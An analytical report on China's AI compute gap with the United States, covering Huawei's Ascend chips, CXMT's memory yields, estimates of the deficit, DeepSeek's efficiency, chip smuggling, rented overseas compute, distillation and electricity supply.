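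SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and outside estimates vary widely. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports of yields below 50 per cent at the 7-nanometre class, against 90 per cent for TSMC. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tight export controls, cites estimates of 5 to 20 per cent for Ascend chips.

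Memory is an even tighter limit. China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that 35 per cent of its HBM dies work and that 70 per cent of those survive stacking and packaging, an overall yield of about 25 per cent. In October 2026 CXMT was preparing limited production of a newer generation, HBM3E, with yields of 20 to 30 per cent, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, gets about 70 per cent.

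CXMT also has a commercial reason to make ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. A worldwide memory shortage has pushed up the price of ordinary DRAM so far that CXMT's operating margin reached about 70 per cent in early 2026. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and each bit sells at a better margin. Wang and colleagues found no HBM project in the prospectus for CXMT's stock-market listing. They still expect CXMT to raise its HBM production from about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, partly because they expect the government to press for it.

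### Chips designed around a shortage

Until recently Huawei relied on foreign parts. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used logic dies made by TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, count more than 2.9 million dies that Huawei got from TSMC in breach of the controls. They also count 13 million stacks of foreign HBM that reached China. Samsung shipped 7 million of these in the month after Washington announced limits on HBM in December 2024, before the limits took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of the stockpile in 2026.

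The design of the Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship of 2026, reflects these limits. Huawei replaced the 910C's two logic dies, each about 665 square millimetres, with two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch AI's phone-chip example, this would raise the yield from about 18 to 35 per cent. The smaller dies also made each chip weaker. The 950 has about half the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, and about a seventh of that of the B300, Nvidia's flagship of 2025.

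Huawei also split the 950 into two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR uses slower memory that is probably closer to the kind in phones, which CXMT can make in large quantities. This version suits the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the whole prompt at once and arithmetic matters more than memory speed. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which can also generate the answer efficiently and train models.

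| Chip | Expected or actual timing | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1.6 | Avoids HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | August 2026 | 4 | Uses HBM |
| Ascend 960 | Early 2027 | 9.6 | Twice the computing power of the 950 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 14.4 | Twice the computing power of the 960 |
| Ascend 990 | 2030 | Not announced | Stacked logic dies |

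ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026) reports that Huawei has moved the 960's release forward from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. Its memory would be faster than the B300's 8 terabytes per second, although Nvidia's Rubin already reaches 22. For the 960's memory, Huawei plans to use HBM of its own design, made by bonding whole wafers together. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) points out that the bonding requires very precise alignment, which could lower yields and raise costs.

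Nobody outside Huawei seems to know who makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in its Ascend 950DT. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* says that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume and that Huawei does not name its supplier. Yet Huawei has been deploying the chip since August. If it has a supplier that analysts have missed, their estimates of Huawei's output are too low.

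Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, while Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 and its new SuperPoD links up to 8,192. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with every other at full speed, but data for a distant chip in the SuperPoD has to pass through shared connections that may be congested. The SuperPoD's performance therefore depends heavily on software that keeps related work close together, and Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

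### What the estimates divide by what

Published figures for Huawei's output range from about 0.5 per cent to 5 per cent of the American total. Much of the range comes from differences in what people count as Huawei's output and as the American total.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, compares Huawei with Nvidia alone. Its best-known estimates put Huawei's aggregate computing power at 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These assume McGuire's aggressive case, in which Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's share falls because Nvidia is also increasing production and is improving its chips faster. McGuire's median case assumes half as many Ascends and puts Huawei's share at under 3 per cent, falling to 1 per cent by 2027.

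The aggressive case has proved fairly realistic about chip numbers. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei did produce 800,000 chips in 2025, and it expects 1.5 million in 2026, halfway between McGuire's two cases.

IFP compares Huawei with all American chip designers, including Google, Amazon and AMD. It expects the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s from the American companies in 2026 and 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, which is 0.9 to 2.3 per cent of the American total. IFP attributes 4.34 million of that total to Nvidia. Huawei's figure is 1.4 to 3.7 per cent of Nvidia's, which is close to McGuire's range.

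Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output would be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. At IFP's conversion rate of about 3.8 H100s to a B300, Huawei's output would be about 232,000 B300-equivalents, well above the top of IFP's range. Most of the difference comes from the 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips that Epoch AI includes. IFP wrote in October 2025, before Huawei began mass-producing this chip without HBM. Without the 950PRs, Epoch AI's figure would be about 132,000 B300-equivalents, which is within IFP's range.

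| Estimate for 2026 | Chinese side | American side | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million Huawei chips | Nvidia | 4% |
| IFP | Huawei | All American designers | 0.9–2.3% |
| IFP, no imports or smuggling | All Chinese designers | Chips that stay in the United States | About 3% |
| Epoch AI, all memory | Huawei | Nvidia | Just under 4% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese-made HBM only | Huawei | Nvidia | About 0.5% |

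Epoch AI's lowest estimate of Huawei's production assumes that it uses only Chinese HBM and has no stockpile, smuggled memory or 950PRs. In that case, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, so the total gap in computing power is nearly 200 times. By 2028, Epoch AI expects CXMT's expansion to cut the memory gap to 11 times, which would solve most of China's memory problem. But China's logic dies would then hold it back, because Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte would grow to about 9 times, leaving a total gap of about 100 times.

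The forecast for 2028 is much less certain than the one for 2026, because Nvidia hasn't settled the memory or speed of the chip it will sell that year. The gap looks smaller when measured by memory bandwidth, which matters most when a model writes long answers. On that measure, it falls from 71 times in 2026 to 32 times in 2028.

The size of the deficit also depends on the number format used to measure it. Nvidia's newer chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which triples the B300's speed compared with 8-bit numbers, but developers have mostly used 8-bit numbers for training. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the American advantage in chips made in 2026 would be 21 times using 8-bit numbers and 49 times using 4-bit numbers.

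The estimates agree partly because they share sources. Both IFP and Epoch AI rely on SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Patel works, for CXMT's production, so a mistake in its figures would affect both. McGuire and IFP also argue for keeping the controls. Still, the deficit would be large even if the estimates were seriously wrong. If Huawei made three times as much as Epoch AI thinks, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

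### Spare dies and faster inference

SemiAnalysis has been unusually optimistic about SMIC. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that SMIC's advanced lines would process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that a small share of those wafers would be enough to make more than a million Ascend dies. Using all of them for Ascend would produce tens of millions of dies a year. Huawei is also building its own factories.

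But a logic die without memory is useless for most AI work. Patel and colleagues calculated that in 2026 SMIC could supply enough dies for more than 5 million 910Cs, while CXMT could supply enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000. They doubted that Huawei could reach even a million chips without more foreign HBM. Huawei will probably exceed a million with the 950PR, but only because half of its chips now use memory that Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for leading models.

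Huawei's 950DT does better at inference, the work of running a model after training, than its arithmetic power would suggest. It has a seventh of the B300's arithmetic power, but DeepSeek published figures in late 2026 showing that one 950DT does 30 to 40 per cent of the work of a B200, an earlier version of the B300. Inference depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and the 950DT has half as much as a B200. 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* reports that Chinese media compared DeepSeek's figures with Nvidia's published tests and placed the 950DT slightly ahead of the H200. DeepSeek wrote the software itself, so other developers may get less out of the same chip.

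Memory again limits how much this helps. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, a quarter of them with smuggled HBM. Each has about 35 per cent of the performance of a B200, so together they would equal about 112,000 B200s. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in the same year, most of them better than a B200.

### Giving one laboratory everything

Total chip output may matter less than how much of it the best laboratory gets. Chinese companies have spread their chips across dozens of developers, but Beijing could in principle give all of Huawei's output to one of them. Washington would find it much harder to do the same with Nvidia's.

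On IFP's figures, an American laboratory that got 15 per cent of American output in 2026 would have the equivalent of 1.03 million B300s. A Chinese laboratory that got 15 per cent of Huawei's output would have the equivalent of 9,300 to 24,000, so the American laboratory would have 43 to 111 times as much compute. If the Chinese laboratory got everything Huawei makes, the American laboratory would have 6 to 17 times as much. On Epoch AI's figures, an American laboratory with 15 per cent of Nvidia's output would have about 4 times as much compute as a Chinese laboratory with all of Huawei's.

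Concentrating chips in one laboratory therefore shrinks the gap between the leading laboratories by a factor of almost seven. A laboratory with the equivalent of 880,000 H100s would also be large by recent standards. In its study of chip smuggling, Epoch AI describes 660,000 as comparable to what Elon Musk's xAI had at the end of 2025. In theory, a determined Chinese government could give one laboratory about as much new computing power in 2026 as a leading American laboratory had owned a year earlier.

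Some of that power would be hard to use. The 950PRs account for more than 40 per cent of the total and are poorly suited to training. Excluding them, the American laboratory would have about 7 times as much. The rest would be a mix of 910Cs and 950DTs, running on software that has already caused one large training attempt to fail. Huawei says it is still testing the large 950DT systems meant for training and expects to supply them in volume only around the end of 2026.

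Concentrating chips in one laboratory also would not increase the total supply. Every Ascend that Beijing gave that laboratory would have to come from an internet company, a factory, a hospital, a police force or the PLA. The adoption targets in the AI+ plan add to demand, because each use requires inference. The government could deprive the rest of the economy of chips for a year to train one excellent model, but it would then lack the chips to run the millions of copies that Amodei imagines.

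Some concentration is happening without an order. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but they have only as much arithmetic power as about 21,000 B300s. The American laboratory in the example would receive almost fifty times as much arithmetic power.

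### Do the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Ding and other critics think the controls push China into building the industry Washington fears. The November 2026 rule on remote access has given them new evidence. Orders for the 950DT rose so sharply afterwards that some recent customers will have to wait until the second half of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule would hurt Chinese AI in the short term but speed up the development of domestic alternatives. Earlier in the year, Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*.

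The critics also have some support from history, since losing access to Nvidia did more to change what Chinese companies bought than five years of official encouragement had. The Chinese government identified chips as a weakness in its 2017 plan, but customers kept buying American ones. Blablová and Rahman report that Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, and Nvidia's chief executive said in May 2025 that its share had fallen to 50 per cent.

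New customers also help Huawei improve its software. Nvidia's software is good partly because demanding developers have spent years finding its faults. Chinese developers with few alternatives can now do the same for Huawei. DeepSeek has published the code it uses to run its models on Ascend chips. Epoch AI thinks this could eventually make Huawei's software competitive.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, rejects the criticism. Feith (2026) told senators in *AI and the American Dream* that China came to lead or compete strongly in high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries, electric cars and drones without comparable American controls. Like Amodei, he thinks selling chips to Beijing would only subsidise an effort it is already determined to make. IFP adds that Beijing would keep reserving part of the market for Huawei even if Nvidia could sell freely. In 2025,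 Chinese regulators barred companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed.

Feith's examples are good evidence that Beijing would have pursued its own chips anyway, but little evidence of how fast it would have done so. CXMT is starting HBM3E production at yields too low to make much sense if its customers could freely buy Korean memory. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 and was the world's fourth-largest buyer two years later. It is hard to believe that either company would have moved as fast without the controls.

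Separating the controls on finished chips from those on memory and chipmaking machines resolves much of the disagreement. Blocking Nvidia's sales gives Huawei customers, money and practice, while blocking HBM and lithography machines limits how many chips it can make. Huawei already sells everything it produces, so extra demand can't raise its output much, but extra memory could. The calculation by Patel and colleagues, 5 million chips with enough memory against 300,000 without, is the clearest measure of how much the limits on HBM reduce China's chip output.

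The controls probably leave China with much less compute this decade and also bring forward the date when it can do without American suppliers. Nobody has a good estimate of how far forward, because China's chip industry would have grown anyway, and there is no way to observe how fast it would have grown without the controls.

### Dates for catching up

Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Ascend chip to come close to the performance of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. In memory, people familiar with CXMT put the company three to five years behind the leaders, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. CXMT plans to expand HBM production in 2027.

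Huawei hopes to get around the limits of SMIC's machines by stacking one logic die on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and plans to use the method in an Ascend chip in 2030. It aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. TSMC expects to have such a process by 2029, and Nvidia will reportedly ship a chip with stacked logic in 2028. Stacking also worsens yield problems, because both dies must work. Chinese lithography machines able to replace ASML's best will probably not arrive before the 2030s.

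Epoch AI gives the most optimistic case for total computing power, in which Chinese memory makers expand HBM wafer production eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, or 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. If one Chinese laboratory received all of these chips, it would get about as much new computing power as a laboratory that received 15 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028. It might therefore come within about two years of its American rivals in new hardware by 2030, if everything goes well for China and Beijing accepts that everyone else would go without the chips.

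None of these forecasts predicts that Huawei will match Nvidia's total output by 2030. Until then, a Chinese lead would have to depend mainly on chips from other companies or on methods that need far fewer chips.

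## DeepSeek and the ways around the chip shortage

Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. One reason is that Chinese laboratories do much of their training on Nvidia chips, which they bought when doing so was legal, smuggled in or rented abroad. They also use their chips carefully and copy good ideas quickly. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, is the best-documented case because it publishes detailed technical reports with its models.

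### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million bought

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. R1 is V3 with additional training that rewards the model for reaching correct answers after writing out its reasoning. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. DeepSeek later reported that the additional training for R1 cost $294,000. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule by slowing the connections between chips, and could legally sell it to China until Washington banned it in October 2023.

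The $5.6 million figure covers only the final training run. According to DeepSeek's own report, it excludes the cost of buying the chips, salaries and all earlier experiments. Many investors took it to be the full price of catching up with American laboratories, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. SemiAnalysis estimated at the time that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation as those used in the training run.

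The savings were real, though. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts, only a few of which work on each piece of text. It has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion at a time. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones, and compressed the model's record of earlier text. Its engineers wrote software that sends data between chips while the chips are still calculating, which partly made up for the H800's slow connections. American laboratories could use all these methods too, and Google researchers had developed mixtures of experts years earlier.

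DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Anthropic cites reports from the US government and the press that DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips that are banned from sale to China. If they are right, V4 is weak evidence of what a laboratory can do with Chinese hardware. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in the paper that accompanied V3.2 in December 2025.

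### Eight months behind, or four

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested V4 in April and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. In CAISI's tests, V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek reported results level with those of models only two months old.

| Test | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 |
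|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

CAISI combined the results using a method that examiners use to compare students who have taken exams of different difficulty. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by about three. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

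V4 did nearly as well as the American models on well-known public tests, but much worse on two that are not public, the program-rewriting test and the abstract puzzles. DeepSeek may have tuned V4 for the well-known tests, or V4 may be weaker at the skills the other tests measure. The choice and weighting of tests matter a great deal. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, even though V4 did worst in hacking, which had only one test, and V4 took only part of it. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls.

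Other measurements give a shorter lag. In May 2026 Epoch AI put it at four months for open models. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, but this figure compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Z.AI claimed in August that it had matched Anthropic's Mythos, which appeared in April. That would also mean a lag of about four months, but the claim is the company's own. CAISI (2025) had found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model in November 2025, also trailed the leading American models.

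Even a large compute deficit can produce a lag of only months, because the follower soon has enough compute to match today's leader. McGuire reports that the compute used to train frontier models has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. If the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's and it learns the better methods at once, a follower with 1/*G* of the leader's compute will match today's leader after ln *G* / ln(4.2 × 3) years. A tenfold deficit then produces a lag of about 11 months, and a 25-fold deficit, roughly Huawei's against Nvidia, produces one of about 15 months.

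Applied in reverse, the formula converts an eight-month lag into a compute deficit of about five times, and a four-month lag into one of little more than two times. The formula is crude, but the result suggests that Chinese laboratories have much more compute than Huawei could supply, or that they get some of their capability without using the compute it would normally require.

### H200s waiting in Hong Kong

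The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China since January 2026, under certain conditions. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists three: China may receive no more than half as many chips as American customers buy, an outside laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and a 25 per cent tariff applies as they pass through the country. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

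Few of the chips have arrived. Feith told senators in June that China had received none as of April. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, and Beijing had not yet allowed them into the mainland. An H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so $2.4 billion would pay for only a fraction of those 600,000. Either Nvidia booked most of them in another period, it had not booked them as sales, or the 600,000 figure is wrong.

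On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the company gave no reason but was under scrutiny over its sales in China. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before and returned later in the month. Washington still allows officials to approve H200 sales case by case but bans the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

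Beijing did not let in the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which bears on what it wants. For training, they have as much arithmetic power as 600,000 H100s, or about two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. A government that thought a decisive lead was two years away, and wanted to win it, would surely have let them in. But McGuire read an earlier refusal of weaker Nvidia chips as a bargaining tactic, and Feith suggests that some in Beijing are holding out for Blackwells while others want to force laboratories to use Huawei's chips. A simpler possibility, Feith adds, is that Chinese companies were already getting better chips by other means.

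### Smuggled servers

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia chips, and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, from April and May 2025. It also says that brokers sent on most of what the front company had ordered. Epoch AI assumes for its own calculation that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth went to China. No court has ruled on the charges.

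Epoch AI found allegations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected, so it assumed a detection rate anywhere between 10 and 80 per cent, which gave a median estimate of about 530,000. A separate calculation, based on the number of Chinese dealers and the size of their deals, gave about 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two into an estimate of 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two results are fairly close, which is somewhat reassuring, although a few of the same cases were used in both calculations.

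Nvidia denied for years that its chips were being diverted to China. In early December 2026, Huang acknowledged to members of Congress that some had been, according to Republic World's *'Missed Nvidia for Like 2 Weeks...'*. The members had questioned him about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites.

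### Rented chips in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies can use chips in foreign data centres remotely, without importing them. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in Southeast Asian data centres on chips they could not import. According to Feith, Washington stopped enforcing one rule in May 2025 without replacing it, which apparently let Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore buy Blackwell servers. The Commerce Department did not state until 31 May 2026 that these purchases required a licence.

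Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is all the compute left for hire after she subtracted the American laboratories' needs, so it is a ceiling. She thinks the truth is probably near the lower figure, which comes from press reports of particular deals. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimate about a million.

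These figures largely explain the lag. Epoch AI estimates that China owned about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Adding between 670,000 and a million rented ones gives about 3 million. King counts roughly 16 million at the main American cloud companies, some of them rented to Chinese customers. The United States therefore had five or six times as much usable compute as China, close to the ratio the formula predicts from an eight-month lag. The match is partly luck, since neither side devotes all its chips to its best laboratory. King also uses a lower estimate of China's own chips for 2026, under 5 per cent of the American total, which would widen the gap.

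The November 2026 rule on remote access targets this route, but it requires a licence only above a certain amount of compute. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the computing power of about 750 H100s and says operators with existing Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share their work.

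Seven hundred and fifty H100s could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in about five months. A company could also run several unconnected data centres, each below the threshold. That would be enough for many experiments and for serving customers, but not for a single very large training run.

The rule may not survive. WilmerHale notes that the Commerce Department used to say it had no authority over renting out computing power, and had asked Congress for a law to change that. If the rule holds, it could hurt China more than the end of H200 sales does. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. The licensed chips were bringing in less than $10 billion a year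 for Nvidia. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to put $44 billion to $62 billion of the company's revenue at risk next year, UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China* reports.

### Training on American answers

Distillation also saves compute. A laboratory sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so it gets worked solutions without discovering how to produce them. American companies forbid customers to do this to build rival models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. In its May paper, Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones through such "attacks" and chips from abroad. OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints.

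Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, thought this was too few to have had much effect on V4. But DeepSeek's own work shows that small numbers can matter. It used 800,000 examples generated by R1 to turn ordinary models from other developers into fairly good reasoners. Anthropic attributed far more exchanges than that, some 13 million, to MiniMax.

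In ChinAI, Ding cites Lambert's argument that Anthropic's broad language could hurt American developers, many of whom also train on the outputs of other models. Ding adds that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books is poorly placed to complain. That is a fair point about Anthropic's standing, but it does not change how much the Chinese labs gained.

No outsider can measure that gain. CAISI's results are what one would expect if V4 had learned the answers to familiar kinds of question better than the underlying skill, but training too hard for public tests would produce the same pattern without any distillation. DeepSeek's published methods are real engineering that nobody could have copied from Claude's answers. Distillation probably shortens the lag, but it is probably not the main reason the lag is short. It also works only on models that customers can use,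 so Anthropic made Mythos much harder to copy when it gave the model only to selected partners in April.

### The same model in fewer copies

A benchmark tests one copy of a model on one task at a time. CAISI ran V4 on its own rented Nvidia chips, so its results measure the model's capability but not how many copies DeepSeek could run. If two countries had identical models and one had five times the compute, they would get the same scores on an ordinary test, but the country with more compute could run five times as many copies or let each copy work five times as long on a problem. For anyone who fears Amodei's millions of tireless geniuses, the number of copies therefore matters at least as much as the lag.

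The gap in capacity seems likely to widen. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, and cites a forecast of nine times by 2027. V4 offsets a little of this because it cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of CAISI's seven tests. Besides the chip shortage, low use of cloud computing also limits deployment in China. Ding points out that Chinese businesses use it at half the American rate, despite having strong domestic suppliers.

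CAISI's estimate of the lag also excludes unreleased models. A laboratory can use a new model for its own research long before it sells access, and this internal use matters most if AI begins to speed up AI research.

### Whether a follower can be first

Anthropic argues that a compute advantage can grow into the runaway lead that Amodei fears. Laboratories need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods, and once models do the research, a laboratory with more chips will be able to run more of them.

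How fast the lead grows depends on how much extra chips speed up research. Suppose the leader has five times the compute and research speed rises with the square root of compute, because some work has to wait for other work to finish. The leader then moves about 2.2 times as fast. If the follower had to discover everything itself, a lead of eight months would become nearly fifteen after a year. In practice, ideas have leaked through papers, departing staff and the models themselves, which is largely why the lag has stayed roughly stable. If AI produces improvements faster than they leak, a follower with less compute cannot keep up by relying on leaks, let alone get ahead.

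A new method that needs far less compute could let the follower overtake the leader. DeepSeek's record shows that a small team can find large savings, and a shortage gives it a reason to look. But the leader can usually adopt a more efficient method and run it on more chips, so efficiency alone does not put the follower ahead. The follower would have to keep the method secret, and the method would have to gain little from additional chips. So far DeepSeek has published its methods, and they have made chips more useful. A compute shortage makes such a discovery less likely, because the follower can run fewer experiments, but does not rule it out.

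Stealing a model takes even less compute, because whoever copies its weights, which fit on a few ordinary storage drives, gets the result of the training without doing any. A shortage of chips doesn't prevent this. But the thief only gets a model as good as the one it stole, while the victim keeps working on the next one and can run many more copies of both. To get ahead, the thief would have to keep stealing or make better use of what it had.

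A long pause by American laboratories alone could let China overtake them without stealing anything, even with a shortage of chips. At the present pace, an eight-month pause would use up the lead that CAISI measured. China would probably need longer than that to catch up, because it would soon run out of new American models to distil and would have to make the last discoveries with its own chips. The risk of being overtaken is why Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they lead.

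Slow returns to compute would help China less directly. If more compute produced only small improvements, Chinese models would catch up, but then nobody would have a decisive lead. On Ding's slower timetable, today's compute deficit would matter little anyway.

Until about 2030, the chip shortage prevents China from taking the lead by building larger models than the Americans with the same methods and running more copies of them. To get ahead another way, China would need a mistake or a decision by the United States, or a discovery that the United States could not quickly copy. Even then, China would need enough chips to turn a brief advantage into a lasting one.

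Washington could also shrink China's compute deficit by allowing chip exports. McGuire calculates that selling China 3 million H200s in one year would give it more compute than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029.

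## Electricity, factories, robots and researchers

A country needs more than chips to build and use AI, and China is well supplied with most of the other inputs. Anthropic credits Chinese laboratories with world-class researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but argues that these are "irrelevant" without enough compute. RAND expected in June 2025 that China's strengths, backed by state support, would keep it at least a close second. To take the lead, China would need one of these strengths to make up for its shortage of chips.

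### Cheap power for inefficient chips

China generated over 10,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States, and its factories pay less for power, according to The Gentle Light's *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*, which summarises a Reuters report. China also added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity that year, against about 49 in the United States. Much of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their maximum. Even so, China's electricity use grew by some 500 TWh in 2025, more than the 415 TWh that the International Energy Agency estimates all the world's data centres used in 2024.

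The state-run China Daily (2026) reports that State Grid, China's main utility, invested a record 650 billion yuan (about $90 billion) in 2025, while American utilities have to satisfy a patchwork of federal and state regulators. An analyst it quotes thinks cheap power could be "a critical workaround" for the chip sanctions.

A less advanced chip needs more electricity for the same calculation. Scarce power therefore limits how many chips an owner can run, but an owner with plentiful power can connect more of them and pay the bill, as Huawei does with CloudMatrix. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that one CloudMatrix system, with 384 Ascend 910C chips, draws about 559 kilowatts and performs 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second) with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 145 kilowatts and performs 180 petaflops, so CloudMatrix uses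 about 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory wants to match a cluster of 100,000 of these Nvidia chips. The Nvidia cluster has about 1,390 racks, performs 250,000 petaflops and draws 201 megawatts, not counting cooling. The Chinese laboratory would need 833 CloudMatrix systems drawing 466 megawatts. Over a year, the extra 265 megawatts would come to 2.3 TWh, or about 0.02 per cent of China's generation. At 6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost about $140 million a year, which is little for a laboratory that can afford such a cluster.

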